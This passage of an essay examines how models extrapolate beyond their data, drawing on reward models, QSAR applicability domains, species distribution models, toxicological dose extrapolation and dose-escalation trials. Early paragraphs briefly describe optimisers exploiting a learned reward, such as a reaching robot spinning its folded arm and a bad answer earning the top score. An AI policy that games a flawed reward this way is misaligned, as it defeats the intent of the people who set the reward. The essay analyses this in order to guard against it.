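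Decision trees split the inputs into groups and predict the average of each group, so the prediction is constant beyond the last split. A random forest averages many trees, so it never predicts a reward above the highest one in its data. An optimiser has no incentive to go further out, and a KL penalty would normally keep it near the starting policy. But a constant prediction gives no warning when it is wrong. At x = 14, the tree still predicts 45 although the true reward is 0. Such a model also cannot identify behaviour better than the best demonstration, which was the reason for fitting a reward.

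Many neural networks behave much like the joined segments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit eventually stays either on or off, so the network's output changes at a constant rate. Xu and colleagues proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, the slope approaches its final value at a rate of one over the distance. In their experiments with other sizes and depths, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the data, with a straight line accounting for more than 99% of their variation along each direction. Such networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots.

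This is dangerous when combined with an optimiser. The learned reward grows without limit along any direction in which the final slope is positive. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the optimiser needs only one such direction, however well the network behaves in the others. Joint speed was such a direction for the reaching robot that spun its folded arm.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models for language. A text can't move indefinitely far from the training data as a number can, and many language models rescale their internal representation to a standard size before the final layer, which bounds the score. This limits how large an error can be, but a bad answer can still get the highest score.

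Other network designs extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the function they are learning. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers.

### How chemistry made the domain a formal requirement

Regulators often have to judge untested chemicals, so they use QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models, which predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for such models. The third is "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, 2004), meaning a statement of which chemicals the model can predict reliably. To meet the standard, a model needs this statement even if it fits its data well.

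The OECD (2007) guidance on these principles gives the example of a model that relates the narcotic effect of alcohols to their molecular weight, using data from ethanol to heptanol. Pentanol falls within the model's domain even if it was not in the data, but methanol is too light and octanol too heavy. This caution is sensible because a trend can fail outside the range where it was observed. In aldehydes, for example, a toxicity trend that holds for small molecules breaks down above 10 carbon atoms because the larger molecules act by a different mechanism.

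For models with several variables, the guidance describes a leverage cut-off, usually 3p/n, where n is the number of chemicals in the data and p is the number of variables plus one. The average leverage in the data is always p/n, so the rule flags any chemical whose leverage is more than three times the average. The rule is still in use, and *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (2026) applies it to a machine-learning model. This use has a weaker basis than the original one because, as Ash and colleagues note, leverage is linked to the uncertainty of a prediction for linear models but not for models in general.

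In the answer example, the cut-off is 3 × 2/5, or 1.2, and the line's leverage reaches it at x ≈ 6.2. An optimiser that stopped there would get a reward of about 48.3, close to the best possible 49. This is luck, because leverage depends only on the x values, and the optimiser would have stopped at the same point if the true reward had collapsed just after x = 5.

The OECD guidance describes other weaknesses of leverage. A chemical can have low leverage and still contain a toxic group of atoms that the variables don't describe. Adding a halogen atom to the hydrocarbon chain of an ester normally doesn't change how the ester acts on aquatic organisms, but in one position it drastically increases toxicity. Leverage also measures distance from the centre of the data and doesn't account for gaps in the data. With data points at x = 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, the leverage at x = 7 is 0.17, almost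 the lowest possible, although the nearest data point is 3 units away. The rule can also flag the data used to fit the model, as in a fish toxicity model where six of the 86 chemicals it was fitted to were above the cut-off of 0.07.

Methods that estimate the density of the data can find such gaps, but they accept fewer chemicals. A more thorough procedure checks the range of each property, then structural similarity, then whether the chemical has the reactive groups thought to cause the effect, and finally whether the body might convert it into something else. Each check makes the accepted predictions more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Even so, the guidance warns that predictions can be wrong inside the domain or right outside it.

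*A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* found that about 37% of the models it examined had no explicitly defined domain, despite the requirement. The OECD has since added principles for judging individual predictions because a valid model can still produce invalid results, as ASCCT's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* explains. This distinction is especially important for reward models, since optimisation selects the results where the model is most likely to be wrong.

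### When can extrapolation be justified?

Distance measures can only give us reasons not to rely on a prediction. To justify one, we need to know something about the true function that the data alone can't establish, and different kinds of knowledge support different conclusions.

The weakest useful assumption is that the true reward can't change too quickly. The reward is 45 at x = 5, so if its slope never exceeds 12 in either direction, the reward at x = 6 lies between 33 and 57. This assumption limits how far the reward can fall. But it can't by itself prove that any new behaviour beats the best demonstration, because the lower limit starts at a demonstration's reward and falls with distance from it.

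Knowing the general shape of the function helps more. Gluhovsky and Vengerov (2007), in *Constrained Multivariate Extrapolation Models With Application to Computer Cache Rates*, predicted the performance of computer memory beyond the measured range by requiring their model to be monotonic (always moving in one direction) and convex. These constraints are reasonable when a larger memory can't perform worse and each addition helps less than the last.

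Suppose we know that extra detail in an answer has diminishing returns. The last observed gain was 5, so no later step can gain more, and the reward at x = 10 is at most 45 + 5 × 5 = 70. That rules out the straight line's prediction of 87, but the reward could still be above or below 45. To guarantee at least 45, we would have to assume that more detail never hurts. That is the assumption most in need of evidence, and it is false in this example.

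Knowledge of the mechanism can supply that evidence. Xu and colleagues found that networks could extrapolate to larger problems if the difficult step was already built into their design. For example, an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network of roads repeatedly adds road lengths and picks the smallest total. If the picking is built in, the learned part only has to add, which is a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions when there are enough data, extending in every direction from the origin. The guarantee no longer holds if some directions are missing, for example because every camel in a set of pictures stands in a desert. Preference data often have such gaps, and most of what people value in an answer has no known mechanism to build in.

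In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) found a different source of information in the randomness of the data. Standard regression assumes that noise is added to the function's output, whereas engression assumes that it is added to x before the function applies. Suppose a writer who aims for a level of detail x produces anything from x − 1 to x + 1. At x = 5, rewards range from 40 to 48, and the highest come from a level of 6, which nobody aimed for. Ordinary least squares loses this information because it estimates only the average reward at each x, whereas engression fits the whole distribution.

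The assumption has a visible effect on the data. At x = 1, where the true reward rises steeply, the same variation would spread the rewards from 0 to 24, three times as widely as at x = 5. If the noise were added after the function is applied, the spread would normally be the same at every x. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, under conditions that include a monotonic function, their method can extrapolate and least squares cannot. The gain is modest, because the method extrapolates only about as far beyond the data as the noise does, which in this example is to x = 6, one step past the best demonstration and still short of the peak at 7.

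## How do ecologists detect predictions outside surveyed conditions?

Ecologists also have to predict outside their data, and they can sometimes check their predictions by seeing whether a species establishes itself in a new place. Their main tool is the species distribution model. It compares the climate where people have found a species with the climate elsewhere, then scores every place on a map by how well it would suit the species.

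These models assume that the species already lives everywhere it can and that the survey covers the conditions of interest. Climate change breaks the second assumption by creating conditions that no surveyed place has had. An invasive species usually breaks both, since it is still spreading and may reach regions unlike its home.

Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The art of modelling range-shifting species*, fitted many versions of four types of model to 1,183 records of the cane toad, a species introduced to Australia in 1935. They then forecast the toad's range in a much hotter climate. For comparison, they used a separate model that is built from the toad's physiology and needs no records of where toads live. Most of the fitted models gave similar maps for today's climate but widely different maps for the hotter one.

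Accuracy on held-out records did not show which forecasts to trust. Two versions of one method, fitted to the same records, differed only in that the second was smoother. They scored 0.96 and 0.94 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random place with toads above a random place in the region. In the hotter climate, the first version's forecast had a correlation of 0.33 with the physiological forecast, and the second's had 0.67. The physiological forecast could also be wrong, since nobody can yet observe that climate.

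### Scoring how unfamiliar a place is

Suppose ecologists survey eight sites. Four are cool and dry, with average temperatures and yearly rainfall of 5°C and 400 mm, 11°C and 400 mm, 8°C and 300 mm, and 8°C and 500 mm. Four are warm and wet, with 19°C and 1,000 mm, 25°C and 1,000 mm, 22°C and 900 mm, and 22°C and 1,100 mm. The table shows how three methods score four new sites.

| New site | Temperature | Rainfall | MESS | ExDet | Dissimilarity index |
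|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and dry | 8°C | 400 mm | 25 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Hot and wet | 30°C | 1,000 mm | −25 | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| Warm and dry | 22°C | 400 mm | 25 | 10.7 | 0.82 |
| Between the two groups | 15°C | 700 mm | 100 | 0 | 0.61 |

Elith and colleagues introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which scores each variable separately at each place and maps the lowest score. A value outside the surveyed range scores minus its distance past the limit, as a percentage of the range. If surveyed temperatures run from 5 to 25°C, for example, 30°C is 5 degrees past the limit of a 20-degree range, so it scores −25. Inside the range, the score depends on f, the percentage of surveyed sites with a lower value. It is 2f if f is at most 50 and 2(100 − f) otherwise, so it reaches 100 at the median. A second map shows which variable had the lowest score at each place.

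MESS flags the hot site but misses the next two. Warm sites and dry sites are both common in the survey, but no surveyed site is both warm and dry. The site between the two groups gets a perfect score because both its values are at the median, even though no surveyed site is close to it. MESS also counts only the worst variable, so a site that is 25% out of range on one variable scores the same as a site that is 25% out of range on five. Elith and colleagues warned that MESS doesn't detect changes in how variables are correlated, and recommended testing for these separately.

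Mesgaran and colleagues developed ExDet (extrapolation detection) to detect new combinations of variable values. It first adds up how far a site lies outside the range of each variable, as a fraction of that range. A site that is 25% out of range on five variables scores −1.25 instead of −0.25. If every variable is within range, ExDet uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the same thing as leverage on another scale. It divides the square of this distance by the largest squared distance among the surveyed sites, and a result above 1 means a new combination.

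In the survey, temperature and rainfall have a correlation of 0.93, so the warm, dry site stands out with a score of 10.7. But the site between the groups lies exactly at the centre of the data, so it scores 0, as familiar as a site can be. Leverage also fails to detect gaps in the data.

MOP (mobility-oriented parity) avoids this problem by comparing each new site with the nearest part of the data. *Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges* (2013) introduced it as an extension of MESS. The nearest part is usually a small fraction of the reference data, such as the closest 5% in *Potential distribution of Aedes vittatus as an invasive species in North America*, a recent mosquito study. Under MOP, the site between the groups would look unfamiliar, because its closest surveyed neighbours differ from it by 4 degrees and 300 mm.

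MOP normally assigns zero similarity to every site with a variable outside the surveyed range, so it doesn't distinguish a site slightly past the limit from one far beyond it. It also scales distances by the largest one on the map, so the same site can score differently if the map covers a larger region.

### The area of applicability

These scores describe how unusual a site is, but not how large the model's error is likely to be there. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, linked the two by defining an area of applicability, where a model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Cross-validation splits the data into parts called folds, fits the model without one fold, measures its error on that fold, and repeats this for every fold. Their method works as follows:

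1. Subtract each variable's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that degrees and millimetres become comparable.
2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model, such as how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that variable's values.
3. Find the distance from the new site to the nearest training site, and divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training sites. The result is the dissimilarity index.
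4. Calculate the same index for every training site, but search for its nearest neighbour only in the other folds.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the training sites' indices as the cut-off. A new site with a higher index is outside the area.

If both variables in the example are equally important and each surveyed site is its own fold, all eight surveyed sites have an index of 0.29, which becomes the cut-off. The cool, dry site is inside the area, and the other three new sites are outside.

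The fourth step makes the area depend on how the ecologist tested the model. Suppose the folds were the two groups of sites. Each surveyed site's nearest neighbour would then be in the other group, the cut-off would rise to about 1.5, and all four new sites would be inside the area. But the cross-validation error would now come from predicting warm, wet places using only cool, dry ones, and it would probably be much larger. A prediction inside the area can therefore still be poor if the cross-validation error is large.

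Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated cases. They calculated 81 artificial variables from real climate data, so they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. They then sampled between 25 and 100 places, three times for each sample size, and fitted a random forest to each sample. Inside the area, the average difference between the true error and the cross-validation error was only 0.002. Outside it, the true error was considerably higher.

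The match inside the area is partly by design, because the researchers chose the 95th percentile as the cut-off after it gave the best match in these same simulations. The contrast with the area outside is better evidence. In their most detailed example, the variable ran from 0 to 1 and the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, where the correlation between predictions and truth was only 0.16.

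Another test used 500 samples clustered around 50 places. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, where the true error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Each estimate was close to the true error within its own area.

Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that their simulations favoured the method. Each artificial variable was an exact function of climate, so gaps in the data caused most of the error. Where the model lacks an important variable, dissimilarity will be a weaker guide. The importance weights can even hide the problem. If a model ignores rainfall, rainfall gets a weight of zero, and the warm, dry site counts as identical to a surveyed site with the same temperature. The model then makes the same prediction for both sites, even for a species that needs rain.

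The index also gives the same value to a site near one isolated observation and a site near hundreds. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends also reporting how many training points lie within the cut-off distance of each site.

Different versions of the method use different cut-offs. The version published in 2021 adds 1.5 times the interquartile range to the 75th percentile of the training indices, according to Mahoney (2023). If the middle half of the indices runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the cut-off is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. Mahoney's software, *waywiser*, scales the variables separately in each fold, which gives a slightly higher cut-off than CAST. A site near the boundary can therefore be inside the area in one program and outside it in the other.

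### Why agreement between trees is no warning

Many ecologists estimate uncertainty from how much the predictions of the trees in a random forest differ. This works poorly outside the data, where each tree's prediction is constant. In the example of answers with varying detail, three trees that predicted 44, 45 and 46 at the edge of the data would still predict those values at x = 14, so the estimated uncertainty would be no higher there, even though the true reward is 0.

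Meyer and Pebesma plotted a single-variable example in which the interval from a random forest kept the same width however far the prediction went beyond the data, while the interval from a linear regression widened. In their detailed case, disagreement among the trees did not coincide with large errors. The dissimilarity index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

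Using several types of model gives more variety, but Elith and colleagues point out that the models can all be wrong in the same way. For instance, if the toad has not yet reached a suitable region, every model fitted to the records may predict that the region is unsuitable.

### Does dissimilarity predict real errors?

Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*, tested how well these models predict in new regions, using 16 invented species in the real climates of Eurasia. They divided the continent into six regions, fitted 11 types of model to one region at a time, and tested them on the other five. They scored each model by adding the shares of suitable and unsuitable places it identified correctly, then subtracting 1. Perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score about 0.

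All 11 types of model did well in climates that overlapped with the training data, and lost skill as the climate became less familiar. For six of them, skill fell to nearly zero outside the training range, mainly because they classified most of the suitable places as unsuitable. A model that classifies every unfamiliar place as unsuitable is right about all the unsuitable places and none of the suitable ones, so its skill is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other five types still did better than chance, though some, especially the widely used MaxEnt, also classified many unsuitable places as suitable.

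The best method depended on how much of the species' range the data covered. MaxEnt did relatively well when fitted to data from one region but was among the worst when fitted to data from five. Bold extrapolation helped when the data covered few of the conditions the species could tolerate, but mostly added errors when they covered nearly all of them.

For real species, standard tests often fail to show how well a model will transfer. Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, made 56 predictions for three invasive plants, each for a continent whose records the model had not used. Every model scored well in cross-validation with random folds, but the results on the new continents varied widely. Matsui also reports that Yates and colleagues consulted 50 experts for a 2018 review and found that the most pressing gap in knowledge was how to assess transfers.

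Random folds are part of the problem because they usually put very similar places in both the training and test data. Meyer and colleagues instead choose folds so that the distances between test and training sites resemble those between the locations to be mapped and the training sites. They mapped the number of plant species across South America from clustered surveys. For a model using all eleven variables, the estimated error was 24.2 species with random folds and 33.3 with matched folds. A model using only five variables did better with matched folds, with an error of 32.0. Random folds gave the two models almost the same error, so they offered no reason to choose the simpler one.

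A single model can transfer well to one region and badly to another. *Global Potential Distribution and Climatic Niche Dynamics of the Invasive Alien Weed* (2026) fitted a model to North American records of *Solanum rostratum* and applied it elsewhere. The study used the Boyce index, which is near 1 if the plant becomes more common as predicted suitability rises and near 0 if there is no relationship. The index was 0.82 in Russia and Eastern Europe, 0.62 in Western Europe, 0.17 in China and 0.06 in Australia. The Australian figure is unreliable because it depends on only 31 records, but in China the weed is well established in conditions where the model did not predict it.

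### Wrong in a familiar climate

Dissimilarity explains only some of these failures. Pennartz, Tanner and Clayton (2026), in *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub*, studied whitebrush, which grows in separate populations in North and South America. They fitted a model to each population, used ExDet to find climates unlike those in the fitting data, and applied each model to the other continent. On their own continents, the northern and southern models missed about 24% and 20% of held-out records.

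| Model | Records on the other continent in unfamiliar climates | Records on the other continent that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | 16% | 84% |
| Southern | 64% | 96% |

Unfamiliar climates cannot explain the northern model's failure. Of every 100 southern records, 84 were in familiar climates, and the model must have missed at least 68 of those (about 81%), even if it missed all 16 of the others. These figures depend on the cut-off that turns a suitability score into a yes or no, and the underlying suitability maps overlapped more than the figures suggest. Still, checking the climate with ExDet would have given far too little warning.

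In this case the relationship between climate and suitability differed between the two continents. Predicted suitability declined in the north once rainfall in the warmest quarter exceeded 145 mm, but kept rising in the south up to 1,500 mm. Pennartz and colleagues suggest that other species may influence how whitebrush responds to climate, and the two populations have probably adapted to different conditions since they separated. No measure of distance between climates can detect this difference, because the same climate has a different effect on each continent.

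Competitors and predators can have this effect over shorter distances too. *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* (2026) found that predictive power was often low even when models were transferred between parts of a species' native range. It lists new competitors and predators, missing variables and uneven surveys as possible reasons. Allowing the effect of one environmental variable to depend on another generally did not help, as we would expect if the important variable is missing from the model.

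The records may also cover only part of what a species can tolerate. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* (2026) reports that models fitted to mammals' native records had a median AUC of 0.66 (0.5 is chance) in regions outside their native range. The models did worse for species that had expanded into conditions they did not occupy in their native range. Qiao and colleagues found that models could partly recover a species' full range of suitable climates if the data included one edge of it. No model could locate the opposite edge when the data didn't reach it, just as the five answers in the earlier example could not prove where extra detail starts to do harm.

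The cane toad study shows how a gap in the records can look like evidence of unsuitability. One model gave a low score to a site in the far north of Australia, although the climate there was well within the range it was fitted on. There were almost no toad records from such conditions, so the model had learned to score them low. This resembles the cautious lower bound that penalised excellent play in Breakout. Elith and colleagues then drew most of their examples of toad-free places from areas where the physiological model predicted toads could not breed. Models fitted to these examples correctly identified the far north as suitable.

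## How does toxicology set rules for doses that were never tested?

A regulator who limits a chemical in drinking water has to choose a number, unlike an ecologist, who can leave an unfamiliar place blank on a map. People often take in far less of the chemical than any study has tested, so the regulator has to extrapolate. Toxicologists have rules for how far to trust a fitted curve and what to assume beyond that point.

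### Two curves that the data cannot separate

PFOS is an industrial chemical that persists in the human body. Grandjean and Budtz-Jørgensen (2013), in *Immunotoxicity of perfluorinated alkylates*, examined whether it weakens children's response to vaccines. They had data on 431 children in the Faroe Islands, with PFOS in the blood at age five and antibodies at age seven. They fitted curves of this form:

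log(antibodies) = background + f(d)

- d is the PFOS concentration in nanograms per millilitre of blood serum (ng/mL).
- f(d) is the effect of PFOS, which is zero when d is zero.
- The background depends on the child's sex, age and type of booster vaccine.

One curve was a straight line, f(d) = βd, and another was logarithmic, f(d) = β log(d + 1), each with its own fitted β. Each curve gives a benchmark dose, the dose at which the curve reaches a chosen change from the unexposed level. For a 5% fall in antibodies, the benchmark dose is the d at which f(d) = log 0.95. The table gives the results for tetanus antibodies.

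| Curve | −2 log likelihood (lower is better) | Benchmark dose, ng/mL | Lower 95% bound, ng/mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1719.81 | 2.70 | 1.31 |
| Logarithmic | 1719.30 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The line and the logarithmic curve fit almost equally well, since the data are only about 1.3 times as probable under the logarithmic curve. But their benchmark doses differ by a factor of about 20. The lower bounds don't resolve this difference because, like the prediction intervals described earlier, each is calculated as if its own curve were right. The line's lower bound is ten times the logarithmic curve's best estimate.

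The curves disagree so much because the study had no children with very little PFOS. A typical child had about 17 ng/mL, and the published results imply that the lowest concentration was about 6.2 ng/mL, so both benchmark doses lie below every observation. Between 14.1 and 21.3 ng/mL, where the data are plentiful, antibodies fall by 13% on the line and 15% on the logarithmic curve. Between zero and 17.3 ng/mL, they fall by 28% on the line and 70% on the logarithmic curve.

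Grandjean and Budtz-Jørgensen also tried versions in which PFOS has no effect below the lowest observed concentration. This raised the benchmark dose for diphtheria antibodies from 2.30 to 8.48 with the line and from 0.11 to 6.96 with the logarithmic curve. The new versions have the same shape as the originals wherever there are data, so we cannot tell from the children's results which assumption is correct.

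### Fit first, then follow a declared rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separates curve fitting from extrapolation. Under its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), assessors first fit a curve to the observed doses and use it to find a point of departure, which is a dose near the lower end of the observed range. It is usually the lower confidence limit on the lowest dose that the data can support. Below that point, they follow a stated rule instead of the curve, because models with similar fits in the observed range "can diverge below that range".

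By default, assessors draw a straight line from the point of departure to zero extra risk at zero dose, unless they know enough about how the chemical causes cancer to justify another method. Suppose the point of departure is 2 mg per kg of body weight per day, with an extra cancer risk of 10%. The line's slope is 0.1/2, or 0.05 per mg/kg per day. A daily dose of 0.002 mg/kg then has an estimated extra risk of 1 in 10,000, and the dose for a risk of one in a million is 0.00002 mg/kg. No experiment could directly check the risk at that dose, which is 100,000 times lower than the point of departure.

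If there is good evidence that the effect is not linear at low doses, assessors instead derive a reference dose from the point of departure, usually by dividing it by safety factors. EPA prefers a biological model of how the chemical acts, but this requires far more data, and assessors still have to work out how far below the tested doses they can trust the model.

A point of departure set too high leaves out information from the lowest tested doses about the curve's shape, while one set too low depends on which curve is chosen. Ordinary animal studies have about 50 animals per group, so a 1% increase in cancer means an average of only half an extra case per group. EPA considers such studies generally able to support estimates of increases as small as 1% to 10%.

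The ED01 study, named after the dose that affects 1% of animals, was meant to measure effects at lower doses. According to *A general dose-response relationship for chronic chemical and other health stressors*, its data cover at least 20,328 female mice and seven non-zero doses of a carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene. The chemical caused both bladder and liver cancers, and EPA notes that their dose-response curves cross between a 10% and a 1% response. The cancer that needs the smaller dose to reach 10% needs the larger dose to reach 1%, so ranking the two risks at 10% gives the wrong order at 1%. The slopes at 10% can partly indicate such a reversal, because risk falls faster with dose on the steeper curve. EPA therefore asks assessors to report the slope along with the point of departure.

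### Benchmark doses and averages of curves

Toxicologists traditionally started from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose without a statistically significant harmful effect. A small experiment misses more effects, so it tends to give a higher NOAEL and therefore a higher permitted exposure. If toxicologists instead start from the lower bound on a benchmark dose, poor data reduce the permitted exposure, because they widen the interval and lower the bound.

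The bound still depends on the choice of curve, so the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends averaging over many curves. In 2022, EFSA's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* adopted a Bayesian version for animal studies. It uses 16 models for continuous measurements such as body weight, and eight for yes-or-no outcomes such as tumours. The models normally start with equal weight, and each gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the data. The result is a probability distribution for the benchmark dose, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the lower bound.

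Averaging the two PFOS curves, starting from equal weights, gives the logarithmic curve 56% and the line 44%, according to a rough calculation from their fits. The combined distribution has two clusters, and its lower bound is only slightly above the logarithmic curve's own bound of 0.07. Averaging here is much safer than picking one curve and ignoring the other. *bmd*, a guide to software for these calculations, explains that choosing the best-fitting curve and treating it as certain can produce lower bounds that are too high to protect people. But the list of candidates matters more in this case than the fit, because without the logarithmic curve the bound would have been 1.31.

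EFSA also tells assessors to consider alternatives when the benchmark dose is ten times lower than the lowest non-zero dose tested. In the Faroese data, this rule would flag the estimate from the logarithmic curve, which is about 48 times lower than the lowest exposure, but not the estimate from the line. EFSA acknowledges that this cut-off and similar ones have no theoretical basis in statistics and that nobody has tested them empirically.

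The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, accepts Bayesian methods but formally objected to EFSA's version, according to the minutes of a meeting between the two (EFSA, 2023). RIVM argues that biological responses change by ratios, not fixed amounts, and that EFSA's models mix the two assumptions. In one analysis, switching from centimetres to millimetres changed one model's benchmark doses by up to a factor of 50, although the average over all 16 models stayed the same. RIVM also wants clearer instructions on priors, the starting assumptions of a Bayesian analysis. It rejects EFSA's advice to fall back on a NOAEL when the data are poor, because a NOAEL is a single tested dose and doesn't show how little information the data contain.

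EFSA replied that a more varied set of models is more likely to include one close to the truth. In 1,000 simulated datasets, intervals from the older software missed the true benchmark dose 40% of the time, while EFSA's new intervals never missed it. That is a clear improvement, although a 90% interval that never misses is probably wider than necessary. The meeting did not resolve the disagreement.

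The UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) is more cautious about the approach. Its *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) recommends using benchmark doses alongside NOAELs rather than replacing them. Members worried that assessors would treat the software as a "black box", and that choosing only datasets that suit the models would bias the results. COT also reports that EPA and EFSA guidance can lead to different limits for the same substance, partly because EPA still favours selecting a single well-fitting curve.

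None of these refinements can correct the error when all the candidates err in the same direction. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average always lies between the lowest and highest predictions. In the earlier example of answers with varying detail, the true reward at x = 10 is 40, but the straight line, the joined segments and the decision tree predicted 87, 70 and 45, so any weighted average of them is at least 45. We can't detect the error from the weights either, because they depend on fit within the data.

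EFSA says that averaging models works well if at least one of them fits well, but it can check the fit only at the observed doses. Its models are all monotonic, so none could represent a response that rises and then falls. An average of several learned rewards has the same weakness if all of them score longer answers higher.

### Is a straight line a safe default?

EPA uses the straight line because it generally considers this choice protective of health, not because it knows the true relationship is straight. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes a meeting of 17 experts that EPA co-sponsored. Almost all favoured linear extrapolation without a threshold, for cancer and other diseases, unless there was enough evidence for another model.

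White and colleagues' main argument is that people differ. Suppose each person falls ill only when the dose passes a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A dose of 1 then affects 10% of people and a dose of 2 affects 20%, so the population's response is a straight line although no individual's is. Some people are also close to illness for other reasons, so a small extra exposure may make them ill. White and colleagues add that studies of large populations have generally found no threshold for radiation, lead, ozone or second-hand smoke.

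Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reply that variation between people broadens the curve without making it linear. If the thresholds in the example ran from 4 to 14, people would vary just as much, but no dose below 4 would harm anyone. The linear argument holds only if some people have thresholds at or very near zero. Rhomberg and colleagues think this is unlikely for most diseases other than cancer, because the body can compensate for small disturbances. A chemical would add linearly to existing risks only if it acted through particular disease processes. Some of the group worked for consultancies, and one worked for Dow Chemical.

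They also suggest that errors in measuring exposure could explain the population studies. If some people with high exposure are recorded as having low exposure, their illnesses will make low doses look harmful. Even if the curve is straight very close to zero, it may bend before it reaches the point of departure, so a line drawn from that point could have the wrong slope.

The disagreement is mainly about whether an exposed population includes people who are already close to becoming ill. That is plausible for common diseases with many causes, but less so for effects that healthy bodies easily repair. This difference favours deciding case by case when there is evidence, but without it the line is a policy choice about which mistake to risk.

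Drawing a straight line from a high dose to zero can also underestimate risk. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single doses of a carcinogen, followed in some groups by a treatment that promotes tumours. In the promoted mice, cutting the dose 30-fold reduced the effect only 3-fold. A straight line would have predicted a 30-fold reduction, underestimating the risk at the lower dose 10-fold. The high doses had nearly saturated the response, so the curve was steepest at low doses. Stenbäck and colleagues caution that single large doses may mislead in ways that continuous low doses do not, but their result shows that the straight-line default is protective only if the true curve does not rise above the line.

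### Raising the dose one step at a time

Drug trials extrapolate upwards, which is closer to training a policy to beat its best demonstration. Researchers testing a new cancer drug usually want to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. They give a low dose to a few patients, observe the side effects, and only then decide whether to raise the dose.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes the most common procedure, the 3+3 design. Three patients receive a dose, and depending on how many have serious side effects, the next three receive either the same dose or the next one up. If too many patients have serious side effects at one dose, the trial stops and the dose below it becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

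The percentage increase from one dose to the next traditionally shrinks as doses rise. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* gives increases of 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, then 33% each time. From a start of 10 mg, the next doses would be about 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. The 3+3 design doesn't skip any doses, although some statisticians would allow skipping so that fewer patients receive doses that are no longer of interest.

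The same procedure would work well for the answers with varying detail if someone could measure the true reward. Starting from the best demonstration at x = 5, a developer would measure gains up to x = 7 and a decline at x = 8, then return to x = 7, the true optimum. Each measurement replaces a prediction before the next step depends on it. Refitting a learned reward during training works similarly.

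Small groups can still miss serious side effects. If a dose causes them in 30% of patients, there is a 34% chance that none of the three patients will have them (0.7³). If it causes them in 1%, the chance is 97%. The design suits common, rapid side effects much better than rare or delayed ones. It also relies on a simple relationship between dose and harm. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that most assumed that toxicity only increases with dose. About 74% used the 3+3 design, and in 2.3% even the lowest dose was above the maximum tolerated dose.

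Measuring the effects of each dose before raising it cannot protect the first patients, because their starting dose is itself an extrapolation. *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* notes that this dose comes from animal data or from experience with other diseases.

The 2006 trial of TGN1412 showed how badly this can go. TGN1412 was an antibody that strongly activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to the CD28 receptor. Its developers had given monkeys repeated doses of 5 to 50 mg/kg. The paper *TGN1412* explains that they chose these monkeys because the outer part of the receptor, where the antibody binds, has the same sequence as in humans. They expected the monkeys' reactions to be the best available guide to the human response.

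On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 at about the same time. All six developed a life-threatening immune reaction and were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. They all survived, but some had permanent injuries, as *Living in LALA land* reports. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* (Waibler, Sender and colleagues, 2008) later showed in the laboratory that TGN1412 set off a strong, sustained calcium signal in human T cells but not in those of cynomolgus monkeys.

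The monkeys matched humans on the feature the developers thought most important, but their cells responded differently. A similarity measure based on the receptor's sequence would have shown no difference. Likewise, whitebrush responded differently to the same climate on two continents. Smaller steps between later doses would not have helped, because the harm came at the first dose. Giving the antibody to one volunteer and waiting a day would have spared the other five, because the reaction was so fast. An expert group chaired by Sir Gordon Duff investigated the trial, and its recommendations considerably changed how researchers conduct first tests in humans.

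### Knowing which error is safe

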